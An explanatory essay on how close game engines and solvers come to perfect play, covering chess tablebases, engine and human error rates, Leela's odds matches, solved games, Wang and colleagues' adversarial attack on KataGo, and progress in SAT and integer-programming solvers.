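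| Pieces | Positions | Size in the Syzygy format |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 billion | 1 GB |
| 6 | 3.8 trillion | 160 GB |
| 7 | 424 trillion | 18.4 TB |
| 8 | 38,000 trillion | about 2,000 TB (estimate) |

The number of pieces people can solve therefore grows with the logarithm of storage. Multiplying the disk space by a thousand adds about one and a half pieces.

All tablebase formats record whether a position is a win, a draw or a loss. Some add the distance to mate. Syzygy, the most widely used format, instead gives the distance to the next capture or pawn move, which resets the count for the 50-move rule. Syzygy also labels the wins that this rule turns into draws.

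In 2012, a group at Moscow State University finished 140 TB of seven-piece tables with distances to mate. Ronald de Man and Bojun Guo completed the first free seven-piece set in 2018, which revoof announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*.

Work on eight-piece tables continues, and in 2025 Marc Bourzutschky and Niklas Fiekas published tables for positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn face each other on the same file. According to ChessBase's *cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases*, Bourzutschky chose these positions because a blocked pawn can only get free by capturing, which leads to a seven-piece position with a known value. The tables hold only about 1.3% of all eight-piece positions, but Lichess, which hosts them, found that they cover about half of the eight-piece endings in real games.

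The remaining tables are harder to build. In *Tablebase suggestion*, De Man, posting as syzygy (2026), calculates that a table with exactly one pawn and no two identical pieces needs about 5 TB of working memory, whereas the tables with facing pawns needed less than 0.1 TB each.

### What the tables revealed about experts

In 1977 Ken Thompson, the builder of Belle, had a table for the endgame of queen against rook, which textbooks treated as a routine win. The grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could win with the queen against a computer that used the table to hold out as long as possible. He could have won the rook in 31 moves with perfect play, but he failed to win it in 50. After about two weeks of study he tried again from another position and captured the rook on the 50th move.

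Experts had also misjudged some endings. For more than a century, they believed that a knight could draw against two bishops if the defender reached a certain set-up. Thompson's five-piece tables showed that the bishops nearly always win, though capturing the knight can take 66 moves. FIDE allowed more than 50 moves for a few such endings, then dropped the exceptions when tables revealed even longer wins.

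The longest known wins take hundreds of moves. *Eight-piece tablebases* gives a seven-piece win that takes 517 moves to reach a decisive capture or promotion, and 545 to reach mate. The longest eight-piece win without pawns appears to take about 400 moves, based on about 15% of those tables. *Tablebase revelations* (2026) reports a 584-move win from the new tables with facing pawns. All of these ignore the 50-move rule. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024), a talk on tests at the University of Alberta, describes the strategy in such endings as far beyond human understanding.

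These are extreme cases. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) measured ordinary performance in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*. They took about 200 million online games by amateurs and a million tournament games by top players, and picked out every position with six pieces or fewer. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a theoretical win into a draw or loss, or a theoretical draw into a loss. Excluding positions that were already lost left 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by top players.

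The share of legal moves that are blunders, which they write as β, predicted errors well. If a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder, the blunder rate is

β / (c − (c − 1)β).

The best fit was c ≈ 15 for the amateurs and c ≈ 100 for the top players. When half the legal moves are blunders, the formula gives error rates of about 6% for the amateurs and 1% for the top players. When nine in ten are blunders, it gives about 38% and 8%.

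The share of available moves that were wrong, β, affected the blunder rate more than the player's rating did. Players rated 2700 blundered more often when 90% of the moves were wrong than players rated 1200 did when 30% were. In the amateur games, raising β by 0.2 had a larger effect on the error rate than lowering the player's rating by 600 points. A higher rating cut the blunder rate by roughly the same proportion at every value of β. In a few common positions, however, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. Anderson and colleagues could not explain these blunders as deliberate risks, since the players had a forced win and nothing to gain by giving it up.

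### Leela's mistakes by search effort

Engines usually play with tablebases switched on, so researchers have to switch them off to test the engine alone. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) did this with Leela Chess Zero, testing one move in every position that allowed a mistake across nine kinds of three-piece and four-piece ending. As in the human study, a move counted as a mistake only if it changed the game value, so choosing a slower win was not a mistake.

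*On the Road to Perfection?* tested an early network, rated 1717 on Leela's own scale, and a late one, rated 3062. In her thesis of the same title, Haque (2021) added a five-piece ending, king, queen and rook against king and queen, and sampled 1% of its positions. The table shows the error rates over about 20.6 million four-piece positions and 831,000 five-piece ones.

| Simulations per move | Early network, four pieces | Late network, four pieces | Late network, five pieces |
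|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.23% | 1.86% |
| 400 | 0.83% | 0.0035% | 0.086% |
| 800 | 0.56% | 0.0012% | 0.052% |
| 1,600 | 0.39% | 0.0004% | 0.028% |

With three pieces, the late network made five mistakes without search and none with 400 simulations. With four pieces and 1,600 simulations, it made 89 mistakes, 52 of them in endings with one pawn on each side. Even with 1,600 simulations, the early network made more mistakes than the late one did without search.

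These counts test an assumption behind logarithmic returns, that each extra unit of depth removes a fixed fraction of the remaining mistakes. Each time the number of simulations doubled, from 400 to 800 and then to 1,600, the late network's four-piece errors fell by a factor of about 2.8, the early network's by about 1.5, and the five-piece errors by between 1.7 and 1.9. The fraction removed was thus nearly constant for each network and ending, though it differed a lot between them. Two doublings are too few to establish a law, but the pattern fits the simple model and cannot be distorted by draws.

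With search, the remaining mistakes were mostly in positions far from mate. Without search, the network's accuracy depended less on the distance to mate than on how many positions in the table shared that distance. Where there were few, the network did badly even if the mate was close. This resembles Neumann and Gros's finding that AlphaZero's networks evaluate common positions better than rare ones, although Haque counted positions in the tables, not in Leela's training games.

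More search occasionally led to a worse move. In one five-piece position, the network's first choice was a winning rook move. From the 37th simulation the search chose drawing moves instead, and it returned to a winning move only after more than 80,000 simulations. Leela averages the network's estimates over all the positions it reaches. If those estimates are too low for most of the positions after a good move, a longer search can make that move look worse until it gets deep enough to reach the clear wins.

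### Later tests in chess and Go

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared the two leading engines on endings with three to five pieces. With no search or almost none, Stockfish 15.1 made mistakes in 1.47% of the won positions and 1.67% of the drawn ones, and Leela in 1.32% and 1.07%. Stockfish was better with three pieces and in most five-piece endings, and Leela in most four-piece ones. A search of 400 nodes, tried on four sets of positions, removed most of both engines' errors and narrowed the gap between them.

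The comparison is hard to interpret because Sadmine and colleagues made the engines equal by setting both to a rating of 2850, the top of a Stockfish setting that deliberately weakens the engine. Their Leela network also made mistakes in 1.0% of the positions with queen against rook, about four times the rate Haque and colleagues found for the late network in that ending. Error rates evidently depend on the network and settings as much as on which engine is used.

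Composed problems are harder for engines than ordinary positions. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a puzzle with a forced mate that Leela did not find after searching 60 million nodes, because it spent 92.5% of them on a different move. ChessBase shows an eight-piece win that an engine without the new tables rates as only slightly better for the winning side.

Go has no tablebases, because the board fills up instead of emptying. But late in a game the board can split into regions that don't affect each other, and an exact solver can analyse each region and combine the results. In a 2024 talk, Haque and colleagues report matches between such a solver and KataGo from 120 positions in which White can win by half a point. Playing White, the solver won all 120 games, while KataGo, with 100 nodes per move, won 109.

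Extra search helped much less here than in the chess endings. Repeatedly doubling KataGo's search from 100 to over 100,000 nodes improved its results only slightly and inconsistently. In one position, it had not found the only winning move after 200,000 nodes and estimated its chance of winning at 30 to 34%, although the position was a certain win. The positions derive from problems written to show off the mathematics, so the results are weak evidence of how often KataGo errs in normal games. They do show that an engine's rating can rise steadily even though more search barely helps in some positions.

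### What perfect endings are worth to Stockfish

Access to exact answers adds little to the strength of recent engines, which suggests that they rarely spoil simple endings. The Stockfish project tested six-piece tablebases in fast games from unbalanced openings. They added 14 to 17 Elo points to versions 6 to 11, 7 to version 12, the first with a neural network, and 2.7 (±1.4) to version 15. In a test that a forum member posted in early 2026, in the thread where syzygy discusses the eight-piece tables, Stockfish gained 1.3 points over 50,000 games, which is less than the margin of error.

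For comparison, version 15 gained about 25 points from 20% more thinking time. Perfect knowledge of every position with six pieces or fewer was therefore worth about as much to it as 2% more time.

Tablebases solve one phase of the game completely, but they hardly change the results. One explanation is that the neural network and a short search already find the right move in nearly all the positions they cover, as Leela's error counts suggest. Another is that most games are decided earlier, by mistakes made with more pieces on the board. A player who reaches a lost ending gains nothing from exact knowledge of it, although tablebases can also help before that point, when a search reaches positions they cover. Looking up positions also takes time, especially from a disk, which offsets part of the benefit.

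### Which errors count, and which positions

The tests above count only moves that change the game value, so the counts are exact but leave out much of what players mean by a good move. Browne probably kept a theoretical win for most of his first attempt but prolonged it until the 50-move rule applied. In a drawn position, one safe move may set the opponent a difficult problem while another offers an easy draw. Anderson and colleagues point out that choosing the easy draw could reasonably count as an error, but a tablebase gives both moves the same value.

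Measures based on engine evaluations, by contrast, detect small inaccuracies, but many of these don't change the result, and the engine itself may be wrong.

Tablebase positions are also a biased sample of chess. A complete list gives equal weight to every legal arrangement, most of which would never arise in a sensible game. Many are trivial, since the side with an extra queen usually wins whatever it does. When researchers draw positions from real games, they get only games that lasted long enough for most pieces to be captured. These games were often close, and in online games with three minutes per side the players may have only seconds left.

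Endings with few pieces also require a different skill, because the correct move may depend on a long, exact sequence, whereas with thirty pieces a player has to judge plans that nobody can calculate to the end. Leela's error rate with 1,600 simulations was about 65 times as high in the five-piece ending as in the four-piece ones, but only 8 times as high without search. Haque chose a difficult five-piece ending, which explains part of the difference. Nobody can extrapolate from two such points to a full board, but low error rates in simple endings clearly don't show how well engines play the opening.

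### Checkers and Othello

Researchers have computed the value of the starting position in two popular games. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced in 2007 that one of them, checkers, is a draw, after computing for most of the time since 1989. They built tables for all positions with ten pieces or fewer, about 39 trillion of them, and searched forward from the start until every line they needed reached a known value. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, but the proof took only about 10¹⁴ calculations, because showing that a player can draw requires only one good answer to each opposing move. This is called a weak solution because it gives perfect play from the start, but not from every position that mistakes could lead to.

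Long before the proof, Schaeffer's program Chinook played Marion Tinsley, the best human player, who had lost only a handful of games in four decades. Tinsley won their 1992 match by four wins to two, with 33 draws. Their 1994 match ended after six draws, when he withdrew because of illness. Tinsley drew about 85% of the games in the longer match, and checkers is a draw with perfect play, so even a much stronger program could have gained little more against him. By 2004, two later programs, Cake++ and KingsRow, had drawn 620 of the 624 games in a match. Cake++ won three of the other four and lost one, a lead of about one Elo point.

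In 2023 Hiroki Takizawa reported a weak solution of Othello, a game of turning over discs on an 8×8 board, and found that it too is a draw with perfect play. He combined alpha-beta search with a modified version of an existing engine, which guided the choice of positions to prove. Human players had never seemed close to perfect play. In 1997 the program Logistello beat the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, by six games to none.

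Checkers and Othello both end in a draw under perfect play, but the best human players fell short of perfect play by very different amounts in the two games. We therefore can't judge how close experts are to perfect play just from knowing that it ends in a draw. The draw rate among experts is a better clue.

### The rating of perfect play

If skill at chess has a ceiling, it seems natural to ask for its Elo rating. One approach is to plot the errors of human players against their ratings and extend the line to zero. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies cheating in chess, provides suitable data. In University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Week 2+*, he uses Stockfish 16 to calculate the average evaluation a player loses per move, reducing the loss when one side is far ahead. For the Chess Olympiad of September 2024, the fit was

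average loss = 0.3549 − 0.0001114 · Elo.

Regan's line reaches zero loss at a rating of about 3186. This figure is an extrapolation, not his own estimate of perfect play, and it deserves little trust because the data end near 2800 and he thinks the measurements can distinguish players only up to about 3100. Zero loss would also mean complete agreement with Stockfish, which is not perfect. A straight line may be the wrong shape too. Some of his other data from 2024 fit a curve better, and he considers a cubic curve more plausible for extrapolation in one of his models. If errors instead fell by a fixed proportion for every hundred points, as the blunder rates in simple endings roughly did, they would never reach zero.

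Another approach looks for the level at which more thinking time stops helping. The curve fitted to Komodo 9.3's results over successive doublings of thinking time levels off 863 points above the engine's strength in ten-second games. But an engine can stop improving long before it plays perfectly, so Komodo's limit doesn't show how strong perfect chess would be. Jones could measure the distance from perfect play directly in Hex by using a perfect opponent, but only on small boards.

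A better measurement would still not give a single number, because a rating depends on the opponents. If an engine drew 98% of its games against a perfect player from balanced openings and lost the rest, the perfect player would be rated only 7 points higher. The gap would be larger in fast games or from unbalanced openings.

A perfect player's style affects its rating against weak opponents. In a drawn position, it can play any move that keeps the draw. If it picks among these moves at random, it will draw with many opponents whom a good human player would beat, while a perfect player that sets traps will win far more often. Both play perfectly by a tablebase's definition, but their ratings could differ by hundreds of points.

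## How superhuman strength turns into results against weaker opponents

Engines don't need to set traps to beat people from the normal starting position. In 2018 the grandmaster Andrew Tang scored 4 out of a possible 44 points against an early version of Leela running on a single consumer graphics card, according to Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero*. Leela has become far stronger since then, but games against people can hardly show the improvement because the scores were already so lopsided.

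Chess players have long handled unequal strength by playing at odds, where the stronger side starts without a pawn or a piece. An engine that starts a knight down would almost certainly lose against perfect play, so it can win only if its opponent makes mistakes. The largest handicap it can overcome therefore depends on both its own skill and its opponent's errors.

### Odds matches in chess

Early odds matches used small handicaps. In 2007 Rybka, then the leading engine, beat the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest 5½–2½ while starting each game without one of its pawns. In January 2016 Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura 2½–1½ in four games with handicaps of similar size. A knight was still too large a handicap for engines in slower games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that Komodo Dragon, a later version of Komodo, had a combined record of 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses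 in three knight-odds matches against grandmasters.

In 2024 the Leela Chess Zero project put versions of its engine on Lichess that start each game without a knight, a rook or a queen. The table lists their best-known results. A time of 3+2 means each player gets three minutes for the game plus two seconds per move.

| Date | Opponent | Handicap | Time | Score, engine first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
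| March 2024 | David Navara | knight | 5+3 and 3+2 | 3–7 |
| Autumn 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | knight | 15+10 | 15–3 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | knight | 10+5 down to 3+2 | 9½–4½ |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | knight | 60+30 | 3½–4½ |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | knight | 3+2 | 8½–½ |
| June 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | rook | 3+2 | 9½–4½ |
| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem | rook | 90+30 | 22–9 |
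| Early 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | queen for a knight | 3+1 | 14–20 |

The scores against Navara and Liang come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), and those against Benjamin and Caruana come from Larry Kaufman's posts in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). Kaufman helps run the bots, so most of these reports come from people with a stake in the results, though anyone can replay the games on Lichess.

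*Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports the results of Nakamura's two other matches. He lost 14–2 at knight odds in blitz and drew at queen odds in bullet chess, which allows about a minute per player. He had expected the missing rook to help him much more than the missing knight had.

### Why assuming perfect replies loses games

Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings, but they faced different versions of Leela. Navara's opponent used a regular network with a setting called Contempt, which makes the engine play as if its opponent were weaker. Liang's opponent used a network trained for odds. In the games at 3+2, the engine scored 1½ out of 6 against Navara and 8 out of 10 against Liang, a difference of about 430 Elo points. That difference is very uncertain with only 16 games, but the project has used networks trained for odds ever since.

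According to Marcogio9, the project made the network by further training an ordinary Leela network on knight-odds games, in which Leela with Contempt played an engine that imitates strong human players. Regular networks have been trained on few positions from games that start with whole pieces missing. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), they did especially badly without a bishop, evaluating positions as if it were still on the board.

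A search that assumes perfect replies can also pick the wrong move against a weaker opponent. Suppose the engine is a knight down and can either trade queens, which loses slowly, or set a trap that loses at once if the opponent finds the one good reply. The search picks the trade. But if a human finds the good reply only 40% of the time, the trap wins 60% of the games and is the better choice.

More search can make the engine worse at odds chess. Early in a Monte Carlo tree search, the average value of a trap still includes many of the opponent's bad replies. As visits accumulate, they concentrate on the good reply, and the trap looks hopeless. In the thread on the Benjamin match, Kaufman (2025) explained that a deep search chooses whichever move would delay defeat longest against an engine like Stockfish. The team limited the search to about 20,000 nodes per move at knight odds, roughly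 one second of thinking, and to only 800 at queen odds.

Uri Blass objected in the same thread that a correct search would give each of the opponent's moves a probability and calculate the expected result. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, does something close to this. For the engine's own moves, the search works as usual. For the opponent's moves, it works as usual only until a position has received a set number of visits, N. From then on it picks replies at random, with

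probability of reply a = (visits to a among the first N) / N.

These proportions stay fixed no matter how badly a reply turns out, so the simulated opponent keeps making shallow-search mistakes while the engine searches its own moves more deeply. Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

| Nodes per move | Games won, ordinary search | Games won, search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
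| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, extra computing starts to make results worse somewhere above 800 nodes, but with a more realistic model of the opponent, it keeps improving them over the whole range. Joshi adds that the bots gained about 150 points against people online after the change.

It is less clear how much the bots depend on specifically human weaknesses. In the thread on Nakamura's matches, the member M Ansari argued that Leela plays the trickiest moves, which work on people and probably less well on engines. Kaufman disagreed, writing that anyone who is behind in material should avoid even trades, because 8 points against 9 is a smaller disadvantage than 4 against 5. In the team's tests, engines that imitate 2500-rated humans also did about as well against the bots as the humans themselves.

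Playing for an opponent's mistakes can make a player easier to exploit. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares it to rock-paper-scissors, where nobody can exploit a player who chooses at random, but a player who tries to exploit others becomes predictable. People look for such patterns in the bots' play. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes how one player won with a prepared opening line about 250 years old.

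### The clock

Benjamin, a former US champion rated 2473, narrowly won his match at an hour per game. A day later Caruana, then second in the world rankings, lost 8½–½ to the same bot at three minutes per game. Kaufman's *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* announced a starting time of 10+5, which Liang could change during the match. Liang won one and drew three of the four slower games, but drew four and lost six of the ten games at 3+2 in the same match.

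The engine takes a second or two per move in all these games, so a longer time control helps only the human. To win with an extra piece, a player has to avoid serious mistakes until the end of the game. If each move has a 2% chance of being a serious mistake, a player gets through 70 moves without one in about 24% of games. That rises to 49% if the chance is 1%, and to 70% if it is 0.5%.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes the challenge that Xiong won, in which beating the bot took more than 70 moves on average. At first most players chose three minutes without extra time, and the bot scored over 86% in 300 games, mostly against international masters. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move, which gives a player 70 more seconds in a 70-move game. The bot's performance fell by more than 100 points, though part of the change may have come from practice.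 Even so, only Xiong won more games than he lost, and he had a losing record on his first day.

The tournament in Jerusalem gave players 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move and prize money for wins and draws. The bot still performed at a rating of 2321 when it started without a rook. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), nobody beat the bot with less than 97% accuracy on Lichess's scale, and some players lost with over 90%.

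In blitz at 3+2, the rook-odds bot had scored 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses against top-50 grandmasters, a performance rating of 2909. Kaufman concludes that the bot performs about 600 points worse in slow games. Because the usual estimate of the gap between human blitz and slow play is about 500 points, he also concludes that the clock matters more when the bot gives odds. But the Jerusalem field was much weaker, with an average rating of 2166, and the bot allows early draws that weaker players tend to accept. Against the titled players in Jerusalem, it performed at 2417, about 490 points below its blitz level. The tournament is therefore good evidence that the clock matters a great deal, but only weak evidence that it matters more at odds than in normal chess.

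### Handicap stones in Go

In a handicap game of Go, the weaker player places extra stones on the board before play starts. The program MoGo beat the professional Kim Myungwan in 2008 with a nine-stone head start, and Zen beat Masaki Takemiya in 2012 with four stones. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without a handicap. By January 2018, Tencent's program Fine Art had beaten Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, after giving him two stones. In December 2019 Lee received two stones against the Korean program HanDol, and won one of two such games and lost the other.

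In Go, one handicap stone by convention makes up for one amateur rank, but a rank is worth more Elo points between strong players than between weak ones. Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues (2015), in *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model*, cite figures from the European rating system, which puts ranks 100 points apart. Among weak amateurs, a player needs a lead of 400 of these points to win 75% of games, while among strong amateurs, from 4 to 6 dan, 100 points are enough. A 75% score corresponds to a gap of 191 Elo points, so one stone is worth roughly 50 Elo points between weak amateurs and 190 between strong ones.

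A handicap stone is worth more Elo points to stronger players because they waste less of the advantage it gives. A professional who needs two stones against a program is therefore probably more than 400 Elo points weaker than the program, though nobody has measured how much a stone is worth at that level.

### What a missing piece is worth

Estimates for chess vary even more. In 2024 Leela Chess Zero's estimate was about 70 Elo points per point of material, or 210 for a knight and 630 for a queen. In the forum thread *What is the biggest odds that engines will be able to beat* (Blass), Ajedrecista cites a chess program's table that puts two pawns at 500 Elo points, a knight at 800 and a rook at 1,250.

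Matches between engines support the higher figure for the knight. In a rebel13.nl experiment, Stockfish 11 played 6,000 games without a knight against 30 other engines. Fruit 2.1 scored 33%, so Stockfish was about 120 points stronger than Fruit even a knight down. With all its pieces, Stockfish 11 is about 800 points stronger than Fruit, based on the approximate ratings in Schröder's later tests. Playing without the knight therefore lowered its strength by nearly 700 points, although Stockfish had no training for odds games and assumed perfect replies.

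The Leela team uses its figure of 70 points per unit of material for a different purpose, to compare one handicap with another when the engine is already behind. The team's more recent estimates for slow games imply a steeper scale. It expects Leela Chess Zero to play an even match at knight odds against a player rated about 2600, at rook odds against one rated 2400, and at two-knight odds against one rated around 2000. These estimates are compatible with a loss of 700 points for the first missing knight, and they imply a loss of about 600 more for the second.

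These figures give a rough idea of where strength stops making up for material:

- **Slow games:** a missing knight is still too much against the very best players. Someone rated 2800 would score about 76% on the team's own estimate.
- **Blitz:** the engine can give a rook to nearly anyone, and even a queen for a knight to most grandmasters.
- **Bullet:** a missing queen gives the best players roughly even chances.

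The limits on the odds a bot can give strong players are changing in both slow games and blitz. Kaufman's colleagues expect Leela eventually to beat top players at rook odds in slow games. Blass thinks the true limit lies between two pawns and a knight, because strong players would learn from a drawn match and win the next. Xiong's recovery after his first day fits this view. But the bots have also improved, and nobody has played a long enough series of slow games to show whether the players or the bots improve faster.

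### Kasparov against the World

Weaker players can also try to make up for a lack of skill by working together. In 1999 Microsoft organised a game on its website between Garry Kasparov, the world champion, and anyone who wanted to join. Kasparov had White. Each side had 24 hours per move, and the World played whichever move received the most votes. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part.

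Four young players, Étienne Bacrot, Florin Felecan, Irina Krush and Elisabeth Pähtz, recommended moves to the voters, and participants analysed the game in a public forum using chess engines. On the tenth move the World played a new idea of Krush's, which led to an unusual and difficult position. Krush then became the link between the forum's best analysts and the voters, who followed her advice for most of the game.

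The World resigned after 62 moves and four months. The game had reached an ending with queens and a few pawns, in which both sides had chances for a long time. Kasparov said he had put more effort into this game than into any other. He also admitted reading the World's forum, where he could see which plans his opponents were considering. Near the end, one of Krush's recommendations arrived too late for the vote and the World chose another move, though Kasparov maintained he was winning anyway.

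Playing alone, nearly all the voters would have lost quickly to Kasparov, so the World played far above the level of its average member. But the game can't show how much of that strength came from the number of players. The World also had a day per move, engines, and several advisers of master strength or better. A dozen good analysts with the same time might have done as well. A vote among 50,000 people without advice might have done much worse, since voters who favour different plans can produce a series of moves that follows none of those plans.

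One result is also very weak evidence of relative strength. By the usual 5% standard, a single win rules out only that Kasparov was more than about 500 points weaker than the World, a gap that would give him less than a 5% chance of winning, leaving draws aside. The closeness of the game is better evidence, but it depends on judgement and not on a score.

### Beating KataGo without playing well

In odds games and in Kasparov's game, the weaker side gets extra material, time or people. Wang and colleagues instead looked for a program that could beat KataGo without a handicap by exploiting its mistakes.

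The attacking program learned through a training loop like AlphaZero's, with three changes. First, it played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own moves. Second, its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, much as the odds bots model a fallible opponent. Third, it started against early, weak versions of KataGo and, whenever it won often enough, moved on to stronger versions that used more search. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not inspect the weights.

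The first attack used 0.13% of KataGo's training compute and won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the rules. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and trained a new attacker. This one led KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones.

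| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's lead in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% (1,048 games) | |
| 4,096 visits | 95.7% | 539 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 164 |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than any human. Searching about 2,400 times as many positions improved its result against the attacker by 375 points, or about 33 per doubling. Against other versions of itself at low visit counts, it gains about 240 per doubling. The last match used KataGo without the ban on passing, but it is almost equally strong with and without the ban. More search did help, but it takes too much compute to be a good defence.

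The attacker was trained with less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, even though KataGo beats any amateur. No set of Elo ratings can represent this cycle, and KataGo's rating does not predict its results against an opponent that steers the game into positions KataGo's usual opponents rarely reach.

The same strategy works against other superhuman Go programs, and Wang and colleagues report that human experts can learn it and win consistently without a computer's help.

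KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training, but the weakness remained. In 2024 Tseng, Gleave and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attackers, but newly trained attackers beat every defended version, mostly with new forms of the same ring attack. The retrained programs had learned to handle the examples in their training, but not a general rule for when a ring of stones is in danger.

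## Progress and limits in SAT and integer-programming solvers

KataGo's weakness stayed hidden until someone trained a program to find it. Solvers are easier to trust because anyone can check their answers. A SAT solver determines whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. If the solver finds such an assignment, a checker can plug it into the formula. If it reports that none exists, it can supply a proof for a separate program to verify. An integer-programming solver finds the best solution that satisfies a set of linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. Engineers use SAT solvers to verify circuits and software, and integer programming to plan transport and energy systems. Solvers have no opponents or Elo ratings, so researchers measure progress by how many problems a solver finishes within a time limit and how quickly.

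### Learning from a contradiction

A SAT solver usually receives its formula as a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one true part. Suppose a formula with many variables includes these three:

- not a, or not c, or d
- not a, or not c, or e
- not d, or not e

Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which works as follows:

1. The solver makes guesses, for example that a is true, then b, then c.
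2. It works out what follows. With a and c true, the first clause forces d to be true and the second forces e to be true.
3. It reaches a conflict, because the third clause doesn't allow d and e to be true together.
4. It traces the conflict back to its causes, a and c, and adds a new clause: not a, or not c.
5. It jumps back to the point just after the guess for a, dropping the guesses for b and c. The new clause now forces c to be false.

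A solver that only backtracks would also change c to false, but it would not record why. When it later changed b, it could set c to true again and run into the same conflict. With 20 unrelated guesses between a and c, this could happen 2²⁰ times, or about a million. The learned clause prevents these repetitions and rules out a quarter of all assignments, wherever they lie in the search tree.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tested both methods with programs that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style. On a 2019 computer, his backtracking solver finished 4 of 200 formulas within 15 minutes each, and his CDCL solver finished 98. Even on a 1999 computer, the CDCL solver finished 31. Simplifying the formulas beforehand also helped, even without learning. It raised the backtracking solver's total on the 2019 computer from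 4 to 45.

### Branching and cutting

Integer-programming solvers also try to eliminate many possibilities with one inference. Suppose a workshop earns 3 for each chair and 4 for each table. It has four hours for sawing, and a chair takes two of them and a table one. It also has four hours for assembly, where a chair takes one and a table two. With x chairs and y tables, the problem is to maximize 3x + 4y subject to

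2x + y ≤ 4 and x + 2y ≤ 4.

The solver first drops the whole-number requirement, which leaves a linear program, a much easier problem. The best plan is then 4/3 of a chair and 4/3 of a table, for a profit of about 9.33. No whole-number plan can earn more than that.

The solver now branches, considering x ≥ 2 and x ≤ 1 separately. With x ≥ 2, the best plan is two chairs and no tables, for a profit of 6. With x ≤ 1, it is one chair and one and a half tables, for a profit of 9, so the solver splits this case again. The best profit is 7 with at most one table and 8 with at least two. The solver therefore finds the answer, two tables and no chairs, after solving five linear programs in total.

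The solver can find the best whole-number plan faster by using a cut. Adding the two constraints gives 3x + 3y ≤ 8, so x + y is at most 8/3. Because x + y must be a whole number, it can't exceed 2. The new constraint x + y ≤ 2 excludes the fractional plan but no whole-number plan, and solving the linear program again gives two tables and no chairs.

Branch and cut combines branching with cutting planes. It also drops any branch whose upper bound is no better than the value of the best whole-number plan found so far, however many plans that branch contains. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compares old solvers on an old computer with new solvers on a new one. It gives examples of how much the search trees have shrunk, where each node in a tree is one subproblem.

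| Problem | Nodes, old | Nodes, new | Time, old | Time, new | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mas76 | 467,454 | 192,719 | 198 s | 3.5 s | 57 |
| bell5 | 687,056 | 915 | 411 s | 0.03 s | 13,700 |
| neos1171737 | 28,354 | 1 | 116,745 s | 2.67 s | 43,725 |

The faster computer accounts for a factor of very roughly 20 in each row, so little of the speedup on the first problem comes from better algorithms. On the last problem, the old solver needed more than 32 hours, while the new one found and proved the answer without branching.

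### Faster computers or better algorithms

Fichte and colleagues ran three solvers dating from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on both of their computers. The table shows the average number of formulas solved out of 200.

| Solvers | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 53 | 80 |
| New | 94 | 191 |

New solvers on the old computer solved 94 formulas, compared with 80 for old solvers on the new computer. If the best solver in each group is chosen for each formula, both combinations solve 124. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware.

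Progress in hardware and solvers also reinforced each other. The new computer alone added 27 solved formulas and the new solvers alone added 41, but together they added 138, partly because programmers tune solvers for the computers they have. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 SAT Race, solved 195 formulas on the new computer but only 77 on the old one, fewer than either of the other new solvers. The benchmark also understates the combined gain because the number of problems solved is bounded, like the expected score in a game, and 191 out of 200 leaves almost no room for improvement.

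Researchers disagree about how to describe this progress. The solver developer Armin Biere's SAT Museum compares past competition winners on the same hardware. In a talk about it, he objects to the claim that SAT solving has had no major performance breakthrough in close to two decades, and argues that solvers keep getting faster. Both claims can be true, because CDCL still dominates the field and developers have made many smaller improvements to it.

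Koch and colleagues estimate that between about 2001 and 2020, computers became 20 times faster and algorithms for integer programs became 50 times faster, a gain of 22% a year from algorithms. Together, these improvements made solving integer programs 1,000 times faster, so a problem that once took fifteen minutes would take less than a second. Algorithms for linear programs, where theory advanced little, became only about nine times faster.

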